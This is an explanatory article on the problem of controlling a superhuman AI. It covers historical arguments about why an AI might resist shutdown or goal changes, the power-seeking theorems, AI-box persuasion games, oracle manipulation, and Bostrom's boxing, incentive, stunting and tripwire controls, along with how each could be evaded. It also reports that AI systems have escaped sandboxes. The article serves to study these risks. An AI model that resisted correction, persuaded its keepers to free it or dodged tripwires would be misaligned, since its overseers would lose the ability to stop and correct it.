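# The problem of controlling an AI system that is smarter than its creators

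## The problem as Jaan Tallinn states it

The control problem is the question of how people can keep oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is more capable than they are. A crane operator knows what the crane is for, can usually tell when something has gone wrong, and can cut the power. People might lose all three advantages with an AI system that outthinks its makers, and their position gets worse if the system can also design new technology, including its own successors. Mathematicians and computer scientists began to raise the problem in the 1950s. It is now the subject of a research field of some size, and a good deal of the field's early money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of the internet telephone service Skype.

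In *Existential Risk*, a conversation that the online magazine Edge published on 16 April 2015, Tallinn (2015) split the problem into two requirements. An AI must be beneficial, meaning that as it grows more competent, its use leads to the outcomes that people consider best. It must also be robust, by which Tallinn meant that it should stay on the course people want "once it starts developing its own technologies" and building further generations of AI. A system could meet the first requirement but fail the second if it did exactly what people hoped on the day of its release, but a system it designed three years later did something else.

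Tallinn's worry, which he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about competence rather than malice. An AI system could be very good at steering the world towards a state that people do not quite want.

### Why the next version may not fix it

Tallinn told Edge that most technology improves by iteration. Engineers build a first version, see what is wrong with it and build the next. This works only if people can discover the fault before it does more harm than they can bear. Somebody must also be able to take the faulty version out of service, since a better second version is no remedy while the first is still running and doing harm.

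Tallinn doubts that people can count on this last condition. Once an autonomous system can model what its creators do, it can work out that they have an off switch. It then has what he called an instrumental reason to disable the switch, because staying on helps with whatever else it is meant to achieve. He based this on reasoning about future systems, not on an experiment.

Tallinn's favourite precedent for engineering without trial and error comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Before the first test, its physicists had to work out whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Their analysis survives as report LA-602. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he said from memory, warning that he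 might be wrong, that they found a threefold margin of safety. He added that they then got their next very important calculation wrong, on the yield of a thermonuclear bomb. Some of the best physicists alive made that error while working with well-tested equations, and nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of a mind more capable than their own.

### The manager and the accountant

An everyday example makes the subject's vocabulary easier to follow. Suppose a manager who knows nothing about tax law hires an accountant and asks her to reduce the firm's tax bill.

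The lower bill is her *goal*, the outcome her choices aim at. She is an *agent* because she chooses and carries out actions to reach that goal, such as filing returns and moving money, whereas a reference book on tax would only supply answers. An agent in this sense need not be conscious. Tallinn gives the example of a thermostat in *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a winter 2018 profile in Popular Science. Nobody thinks a thermostat has an inner life, but it is an inconvenient opponent for a person in a room that it keeps at minus 30 degrees.

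*Alignment* means making a system's aims match what its designers or users intend. The accountant is aligned with the manager if she wants to lower the bill lawfully and without wrecking the firm's reputation, even though the manager mentioned neither condition. *Capability control* means limiting what a system can do, whatever its aims. The manager does this by not giving the accountant signing authority over the bank account. Each can partly make up for a lack of the other, but with drawbacks. For example, an accountant who isn't allowed to file or pay anything can do little harm, but she also can't do much of her job. *Oversight* is the manager's ability to see what the accountant does, judge it, and correct or stop it.

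A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. An accountant with a comparable advantage over their manager would be better at tax, and also at law, software, negotiation and persuading the manager.

### What the overseer loses

The first case is an accountant who is far cleverer than her manager but builds nothing. The manager loses the ability to judge her work, because he can read every return she files and still not know whether it is sound. Real managers cope by hiring a second accountant or waiting for the tax office to audit the firm, and both remedies bring in somebody about as able as the person under review. No human is able enough to review a superintelligence in this way. The manager can still watch results, but the tax bill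 may fall every year while a ruinous liability builds up out of sight. In terms of the engineer's routine, he can no longer see what is wrong with the current version.

In a 2018 conversation published on the website of Effective Altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, Tallinn described a future in which deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produces systems at or above the human level. Neither people nor the systems themselves would understand how they work. Such systems could not rapidly redesign themselves in a laboratory, but people would no longer be the best planners on the planet, and he expected that alone to cause global instability.

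Suppose a manager checks the references of an accountant of ordinary ability, who then writes the firm's bookkeeping software and later trains her own replacement. He never checked the software and did not choose the replacement, so his initial confidence in her does not extend to either. In ordinary engineering, people write each new version, which gives them a chance to correct the last one. They lose that chance when an AI system designs its own successors.

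The creators may also lose control over the system's supplies. On Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn argued in 2026 that people can still shut AI systems down only because the systems cannot yet develop and maintain their own infrastructure. A system that could do so would be much harder to stop, and he compared it with COVID, which people tried to shut down and which is still around. He asked listeners to picture an AI company that automates one job after another, including the chief executive's, until no human works there and development continues without them. The system would not need to outwit anyone for this to happen, because people would hand over the work to make it cheaper or faster, under pressure from competition between companies.

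If a system has both properties, each generation could be harder to check than the one before, and its designer would be a system that people already could not check. Tallinn was first persuaded by this scenario, in which an accident happens in an AI laboratory when a system that is learning how to learn begins to improve itself and nobody can turn it off. By 2018 he considered it one of several possibilities, and said he rather missed having a single crisp idea of what might go wrong.

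Loss of control is different from misuse. If the manager tells the accountant to cheat and she does, he is at fault but has not lost control. He loses control when he gives an honest instruction and gets a result that he did not want and cannot reverse. The remedies also differ, because an AI system that obeys perfectly would solve the manager's problem but make a criminal's work easier. Tallinn worries about both, and on the 2021 podcast he used synthetic biology to illustrate the difference. An engineered virus could cause a terrible pandemic, but it has no strategy or general intelligence, so people keep some advantage over it. The two problems can overlap, since somebody could deliberately release a system that nobody can control.

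### The prison and the gorillas

Tallinn gave his best-known image for the overseer's position in the Popular Science profile, where he asked the reporter to imagine "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds." The prisoner is the superintelligence, and the children are its human makers. He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system might understand its constraints better than the people who devised them, and so find gaps they could not have noticed.

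The analogy is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it does not prove that confinement must fail. If children managed to build a concrete cell, an adult locked inside would still be unable to get out. Some barriers depend on the builders' cleverness and others on physical strength, and the analogy does not settle which kind people could build around a computer. It also depends on the prisoner wanting to leave. Tallinn said in 2026 that existing AI systems had already escaped from sandboxes (closed-off environments for running software) on several occasions. This supports him up to a point, because it shows that people build flawed barriers even for systems that are not superintelligent. It is still an open question whether they could build a secure one with more care.

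His other standard comparison is with gorillas. Human beings dominate the planet because of their intelligence, he told Edge, not their speed or their limbs, so people should avoid creating something that would put them in the gorillas' position. The obvious weakness is that gorillas did not design human beings, whereas people do design AI systems and can try to choose their aims. Tallinn's partial answer is that he thinks humanity is only just intelligent enough to build a superintelligence, and that an unaligned one is very plausibly easier to build than an aligned one, so people will probably build the unaligned one. This argument depends mostly on the second premise, which he presents as plausible rather than established.

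Other critics have objected to the priority Tallinn gives the question. One was Terah Lyons, then executive director of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profit organisations. She feared, according to Popular Science, that neglecting present problems such as biased algorithms would produce a world nobody wants to live in, though she accepted that some of these problems are early forms of the ones a superintelligence would pose. Tallinn was not convinced and maintained that superintelligence brings threats of its own.

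### Tallinn's route to the question, and his money

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, studied physics, and spent about a decade making computer games before he worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa and then on Skype. He sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005. Two years later, according to Popular Science, he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist in California who argued that superintelligence could end human civilisation. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and posts, put them in order on his phone, and spent most of a year reading them.

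The two men then met for four hours in a restaurant near San Francisco airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, a 2023 interview, dates the meeting to March 2009 and describes Tallinn as a sceptic until then; in the Popular Science account, the reading had already convinced him. Tallinn wrote a cheque for $5,000 to Yudkowsky's employer, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. He has said that he treats arguments like code, looking for a bug and giving the argument some probability if he can't find one. In 2011 he was testing the argument about AI in correspondence with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

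In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with close to $200,000 of his own money, and he later helped to found the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. By 2018 he was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches, hoping one might work. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his main vehicle for giving, recommended grants to 89 organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the total at about $34 million, with 86% of it for AI.

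He also invested in the companies that build the technology. Semafor counted more than $100 million in over 100 startups. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google later acquired, and in 2021 he led the $124 million funding round of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but he also said of Anthropic that "this is proliferation", and by 2023 he considered the plan a failure. It still succeeded financially. Anthropic was valued at some $461 million when Tallinn invested and at about $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. His exact stake is not publicly known. In September 2026, *Rikaste TOPi võitjal peitub portfellis teisigi suurte äride investeeringuid*, in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, estimated his wealth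 at 10.3 billion euros, including the Anthropic holding for the first time.

His stake in Anthropic has not given him much influence. On Manifold he explained that each stakeholder's voice had shrunk as the company's board grew. But the stake does tie a large part of his fortune to an industry whose central activity he wants governments to halt. Late in 2026 he called for a global moratorium on training new AI models, as Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* reported.

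In 2018 Tallinn still placed his hopes mainly in research, and Popular Science described the work of researchers he funded. Some studied confinement, either inside a physical structure or through programmed limits on what the system can do, which is the simplest form of capability control. A few worked on an off switch as a last resort, which in Tallinn's view requires a system that values a world where it exists and a world where it doesn't equally. Others hoped to align AI systems by having them learn human values, including those too obvious for people to state, such as the value nearly everyone places on their right leg.

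## 1951 to 2012: why a capable machine might resist correction

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the question of the off switch about sixty years before Tallinn took it up. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast by the BBC on 15 May 1951, Turing mostly defended the idea that it is not unreasonable to describe a digital computer as a brain. He also asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his answer that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel greatly humbled.

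Turing gave no reason in that passage why the switch might fail, and he described mainly a blow to human pride. He was gloomier in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time for a BBC discussion programme. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, but he did not explain why they would want it.

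### Wiener on speed and literal obedience

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in Science, Wiener (1960) described an IBM program that played checkers by giving numerical weights to factors such as the pieces on the board and their mobility. Between games, it reviewed its record and worked out which weights best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it played markedly better than the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that its maker no longer had fully effective control of it. He meant that the programmer could no longer foresee its play, although the program could not stop anyone from unplugging it.

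Wiener's main worry was that people might understand a machine only long after it had finished its task, even if they could in principle understand any machine they built. He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. People in charge of a fast machine might likewise have a working switch but not know in time that they should use it. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This argument does not require the machine to be cleverer than its owner or to resist him.

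Wiener also worried that a machine might obey too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to make certain beforehand that its purpose is what they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to fight a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

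One passage in Wiener comes close to describing a machine that resists its owner. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a Greek philosopher had his own aims before he was enslaved, while a machine's aims come from its design and training. Wiener did not show that a machine would acquire aims that conflict with its owner's. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness, since many people did not bother to learn what machines can and cannot do.

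### Good's condition

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of machines that design machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, finds it in Good's writing as early as 1959, next to a remark that the important thing will be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The famous version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (How strong this loop is in practice is a question for the section on AI systems that help to build their successors.)

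Good favoured building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often drop this condition, as Gizmodo has complained, although it is the hard part. People would have reason to trust the machine's advice about controlling it only if it were already docile enough to advise them honestly, and by making it that docile they would have solved a large part of the problem.

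By 1970 Good had also replied to the suggestion that people stand ready to cut the machine's power. His reply was a story, which Muehlhauser reproduces. The machine recommends that its operators be well paid, and that they be older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on a machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. The story is a plausible account of how a machine could keep itself running, but Good assumes that it would want to.

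### The argument, premise by premise

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to supply the missing reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then divided the argument into separate claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is still the version that most critics address.

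Omohundro thought that advanced systems would become very consistent agents, for a reason he borrowed from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles without ever improving his position. According to a standard theorem, an agent that can't suffer any loss of this kind behaves as if it had a *utility function*, a score for each possible outcome, and always chose the action with the highest expected score. A system able to rewrite itself would therefore have a motive to remove any inconsistency that could cause it a loss. Bostrom is more careful, noting that an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves itself some effort.

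Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could want only to calculate the decimals of pi. One objection is that such an able mind would see that this is a silly way to spend its existence, or would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom's answer relies on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, a later defence of the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain on every day of the week except Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. In the same way, even if there are moral facts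 that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious limitation is that the thesis covers only which goals are possible, not which are likely to arise in the systems people train. It therefore removes a reason for comfort without predicting any particular behaviour.

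The prediction comes from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals. Three of these aims are directly relevant to correction.

**Staying on.** *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), given in March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so even without any fear of death it would give a very low score to any action that lets this happen. Bostrom adds that this reasoning applies only if the goal extends into the future and the agent would be able to help with it. He also doubts that software would care much about any one copy of itself, since another copy with the same goal would do as well. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013) replies that each copy would usually still want to survive,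 because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Neither view gives an operator much reason to expect that the system would be easy to stop.

**Keeping the goal.** An agent that loves books would consider it a disaster to be changed into one that wants to burn them, because its later self would work against everything it now values. This matters for control because correcting a system often means changing its goals. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might still alter its own goals. It might want others to trust its promises; it might want to satisfy, or frustrate, other people's preferences about its goals; it might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate; or storing part of its goal might take too many resources. Designers might use the second and third if they could build a system that wants to have the goals its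 makers want it to have.

Having more time, energy, matter and computing power helps with almost any goal. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may not limit how many resources a system seeks. A system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep counting them forever, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded. This holds only if counting again uses up nothing else the system values. He grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks the technology to expand easily or is surrounded by rivals of similar power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds rarer exceptions, including a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

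Together, these aims give an agent a motive to resist the usual ways of correcting it, which are switching it off, changing its goal, and taking away its means. Omohundro expected barriers to be of little help, because an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve. For example, a system designed with a revulsion against changing its own code might build another agent and change that one instead. Bostrom argues that the resistance would be hard to detect in advance, because the system would cooperate as long as cooperation was the best route to its goal and change its behaviour when it no longer was. Years of good conduct would therefore be weak evidence about what the system would do with more power.

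The premises show only that the agent has a reason to resist, which other reasons can outweigh. The accountant from the previous section has an instrumental reason to keep her job, but she does not lock her manager out of the building, because she cares about other things and would probably be caught. To predict that a system will resist, we must also assume that it expects to succeed without losing too much, and that nothing in its goal counts heavily against resisting.

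### The theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices, which consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* gives every state a number for how much the agent values being there, and a discount rate makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as the total reward an optimal agent could expect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. A state therefore has high power if it is a good starting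 point for many different goals.

In a simple example, a machine must choose whether to let its operator switch it off. If it does, the only outcome is shutdown, but if it blocks the switch, it can choose any one of three other outcomes. Nobody knows what the machine values, so each of the four outcomes gets a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the probability of a tie zero. Each outcome therefore has a one in four chance of being the best, and in 75% of cases the machine has to stay on to get what it most wants. With nine outcomes available after blocking the switch, the figure would be 90%, and with 99 it would be 99%.

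If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average. The best of the three outcomes available if the machine stays on is worth 0.75 on average, so that branch has more power.

The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The highest number falls on shutdown in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. More generally, one choice may leave the agent with a counterpart of every option the other choice offers, plus others. In that case, when any reward function's rewards are reshuffled among the states in the ways the theorem considers, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

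This precise result applies to an idealised agent that chooses optimally among finitely many states and always knows which one it is in. For the results that resemble the shutdown example, the agent must also be patient enough to care mostly about the long run. "Most" here means most reshufflings of the values, all counted equally, but developers do not assign values at random. If they managed to fix the value of shutdown at 0.9, and the values of the other three outcomes were each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, staying on would be best only about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The number of distinct outcomes also depends on what the machine cares about. If shutdown's value were not fixed, but the machine valued the three outcomes beyond the switch equally, staying on would be best only half the time.

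Trained systems may break the assumptions in another way. Training adjusts a network until it earns high reward in the situations it encounters, but this does not make the network optimal or guarantee that reward is its goal. Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward is better understood as a signal that reshapes the network than as the network's goal.

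Some later work narrows the gap. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a similar tendency appears without optimal choice, in a broad class of decision procedures whose targets can be changed by adjusting their parameters. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind considered an agent that has learned some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Many goals fit those rewards, because the rewards do not determine how the agent values situations that training never covered. Krakovna and Kramár proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown when a new situation allows it to. Their proof assumes that the trained system has a goal of this kind, which only evidence about real systems can establish.

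### Does intelligence bring a drive to survive?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this view entirely in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because natural selection gave those drives to their ancestors, social animals competing for mates and food. Intelligence is separate from those drives. An AI system has no such ancestry, so in their view it will have no urge to survive or take over unless somebody builds one in.

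LeCun and Bostrom both hold that high intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. They disagree about whether a motive to survive requires a drive. Omohundro's use of the word "drive" has not helped, because, as Bostrom objected in 2012, it suggests a psychological tug. Bostrom observed that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet most people do it to avoid trouble. Stuart Russell gave LeCun the same answer in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once somebody has switched it off. If somebody might switch it off and the robot can prevent it, doing so is part of the best plan for getting the coffee.

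LeCun's better reply was that the robot's reason for staying on ends when the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards. He thereby conceded that the motive to stay on can arise without a drive, and the dispute became whether designers can reliably write such safeguards. Bostrom's example of a machine making 32 paperclips suggests that a limited task is not automatically safe. But that machine keeps checking only because its objective rewards ever smaller gains in certainty, and a real system need not be built that way.

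### Is the convergence as strong as Bostrom claimed?

Some philosophers accept that agents can have instrumental reasons but question which of these reasons are common to most goals. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are picked at random. He found that rationality makes such agents more likely to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He thinks the result gives at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

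Survival might drop off the list because the world carries on after someone switches a machine off, and it can still turn out in many ways that the machine would have liked or disliked. The example above treats shutdown as a single outcome, which therefore needs some defence. Suppose instead that shutdown leads to one of three outcomes by chance, while staying on lets the machine choose between three others, and that the values of all six are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The machine then compares the average of the first three with the best of the second three, and staying on has the higher value five times out of six. The advantage now comes from being able to choose, which is one of the tilts that Gallow accepts. It shrinks if the machine has little influence over events, or if people who have switched it off would go on to do roughly what it wanted.

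Gallow's case is therefore strongest where he doubts catastrophe. He is right that a preference for keeping options open does not imply a plan to disempower humanity. But the remaining tilts are still a problem for the narrower question of correction, because a system that tends to protect its desires and keep its options open already has two reasons to obstruct its operators.

In "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence" (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that means-end rationality gives an agent no reason to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it does not fail in this way. The obvious reply is that the agent can act before its goal changes. If a chess robot that wants to win games learns on Monday that an engineer will rewrite its goal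 on Tuesday, it still has the old goal on Monday, and stopping the engineer would lead to more wins. The argument is therefore more convincing for an agent that drifts away from its goal than for one that sees the change coming and can prevent it. An agent that people deliberately correct is usually in the second position.

Several of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Nobody can tell from the definition of intelligence whether a trained system has goals beyond its current task, how consistently it pursues them, or whether it takes its own shutdown into account when it plans. A system trained on human writing might also pick up something like a survival motive by imitation, a possibility that neither LeCun's argument from evolution nor Omohundro's argument from goals addresses. Researchers have begun to test current models for such behaviour.

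## 2002 to 2014: confining the system or limiting it to answers

If a capable system may have reasons to resist correction, its makers can try to deny it the means to resist. They could run it on a sealed computer whose only output is text on a screen. An AI system restricted to answering questions is called an *oracle*. In the accountant's case, the manager would lock her in a room without a telephone and have her pass memos under the door. Only he could file a return or move money, and he could throw away any memo he disliked. But he hired her for her advice, so he will want to follow some of it.

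### The box conversations

Yudkowsky's standard reply to this proposal was that a mind far beyond the human level would talk its keeper into letting it out. People told him they could not imagine any words that would make them do so, and in 2002 he offered to settle the matter by role play. On a web page from that year, he describes two conversations, one in March and one in July, in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. Each took place in a private text channel and lasted at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let him out, although he would have paid the first $10 and the second $20 if they had kept him in.

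The players agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought anyone who read the winning argument would decide it would not have worked on them. He published rules for later games. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase does not count as a release. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but he has to keep talking and cannot consult friends. If he demands a cure for cancer, the other player can declare that the AI has supplied one.

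By his later account, Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, for a total of three releases in five games.

Five games provide very little evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the players had been a random sample of some larger group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the release rate would run from about 15% to 95%. They were volunteers, and outsiders cannot check what persuaded them. A gatekeeper in the game also loses almost nothing by letting the pretend AI out, and a real guard could walk away from the screen or call a colleague. On the other hand, an AI smarter than its creators would be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do count against the claim that text alone cannot persuade someone who has firmly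 made up his mind.

Others have repeated the game. AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists 26 trials run by Justin Corwin and a log of another game, published by its players. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI must persuade a whole committee. This is the most practical idea to come out of the exercise, because whoever builds a box can at least make sure that no single person can open it.

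### What an oracle can do through its answers

Confinement might work perfectly and still not make an AI safe, because its answers affect the world. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined methods of controlling an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A knowledgeable oracle could win its keepers' trust and then bargain with them. It could also give advice with consequences they do not foresee.

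An oracle can cause harm even if it has no goal of escaping. Suppose it is rewarded for accurate forecasts and someone asks whether a shaky bank will fail this month. If it forecasts failure and the forecast becomes public, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, whereas a forecast of survival keeps them calm and the bank survives. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the harmless one. An oracle that favours whichever outcome is easier to predict would be steering events.

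A later remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes this incentive. A random device erases, say, one answer in a hundred before anyone can read it. The makers score the oracle only on the erased answers, and people read the rest. Since an unread answer cannot influence what happens, the oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This works only for questions whose answers people can check afterwards. The forecasts are also least useful when reading them would change the outcome, because they describe a world in which nobody read them.

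The 2012 paper also considers wiping the oracle's memory after each question, which makes it harder for the oracle to carry a plan from one answer to the next but also prevents it from building on its earlier work. Another idea is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate with each other. Agreement between them is some evidence that the answer is honest, but the evidence is weaker if they are copies of one design, because they may share the same errors or reason to mislead.

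### Bostrom's four ways to limit what a system can do

Bostrom gave the subject its standard classification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher John Danaher begins his summary of the relevant chapter, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, with the ordinary difficulty of supervising a hired agent, such as a manager supervising an accountant. Bostrom thought an AI would present an exceptionally hard version of this problem. He believed people would have to put any controls in place before the system became superintelligent. He divided capability control into boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

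Boxing can be physical or informational. Physical boxing means a sealed room and no robot arms, but a computer also gives off radio waves, so the room may need shielding. Danaher uses this example to show that a box may have weaknesses its builders never considered. Informational boxing restricts what passes in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. A single such answer gives the system hardly any room to persuade anyone or to be useful, since one word can't convey the design of a vaccine. Twenty answers can pick out one possibility among a million, so each further question makes the system more useful but less confined.

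*Superintelligence 13*, a December 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, also points to a cryptographic box proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano. The box would use a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so the AI could run without being able to read or affect anything around it. Such computation is very slow, and somebody must still decrypt the answer and decide whether to trust it.

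The incentive method arranges the system's surroundings so that cooperation is in its own interest. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the makers build an AI that values only certain secret strings of numbers, which they hand over one at a time for good work and destroy if it tries to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes that the risk of losing the next string is at least 2% if the AI misbehaves and below 1% if it cooperates. If the greatest possible satisfaction is 1, cooperating gives more than a 99% chance of 0.99, for an expected value above 0.9801. If losing one string means losing the rest, misbehaving gives at most a 98% chance of 1, for an expected value of at most 0.98. Cooperation is therefore slightly better, and it remains so for later strings because each divides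 the remaining satisfaction in the same proportions.

Bostrom doubted that rewarding an AI for cooperating would be enough. The AI might worry that the people rewarding it would die, lose power or break their promise, and take dangerous precautions. People would also have to judge whether its work was good for them, and the AI would learn to do what they approved of, even when they were mistaken. Even when the method works, an agent that cares almost entirely about its next reward has as little reason to stick with a beneficial ten-year plan as to attempt a dangerous one.

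Stunting means giving the system slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. The handicaps must be mild enough to leave it more capable than ordinary software, but severe enough that it can't overcome them. Bostrom considers an AI that is allowed to study only the chemistry of peptides, the short chains of amino acids from which proteins are made. It is hard to be sure that such data are narrow, because a very capable AI might infer much about the laboratories, instruments and people that produced them.

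Tripwires are tests that shut the project down if the system crosses a set limit. They can monitor its behaviour (for instance, attempts to communicate), its abilities (such as unexpectedly rapid improvement at some skill) or its internal processing (changes in what it seems to value). Operators might add a honey pot, a tempting opportunity that only a system with bad intentions would take. A tripwire barely reduces the system's usefulness until it goes off. But each alarm delays the project, and Bostrom expected impatient developers to start disabling the tripwires. A system that knows about a tripwire can also avoid setting it off.

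*Superintelligence 13* objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly buy time, since a team that restrains its AI may be overtaken by one that does not. It adds that a restrained AI might still be useful enough to help people reach a safer position. The science writer Brian Clegg thought that Bostrom had neglected cruder remedies, such as shutting down the power station that supplies the computer. That would stop a system confined to one building if its operators realised in time that they needed to. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) goes further and argues from the theory of computation that no general procedure can guarantee containment (see the section on proofs).

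### Tallinn and Karnofsky argue about a "Google Maps" AI

In 2011 GiveWell was considering whether to recommend Yudkowsky's employer, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to donors. Karnofsky phoned Tallinn on 10 May to hear the case for it. Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript and the emails the two men exchanged until 24 June.

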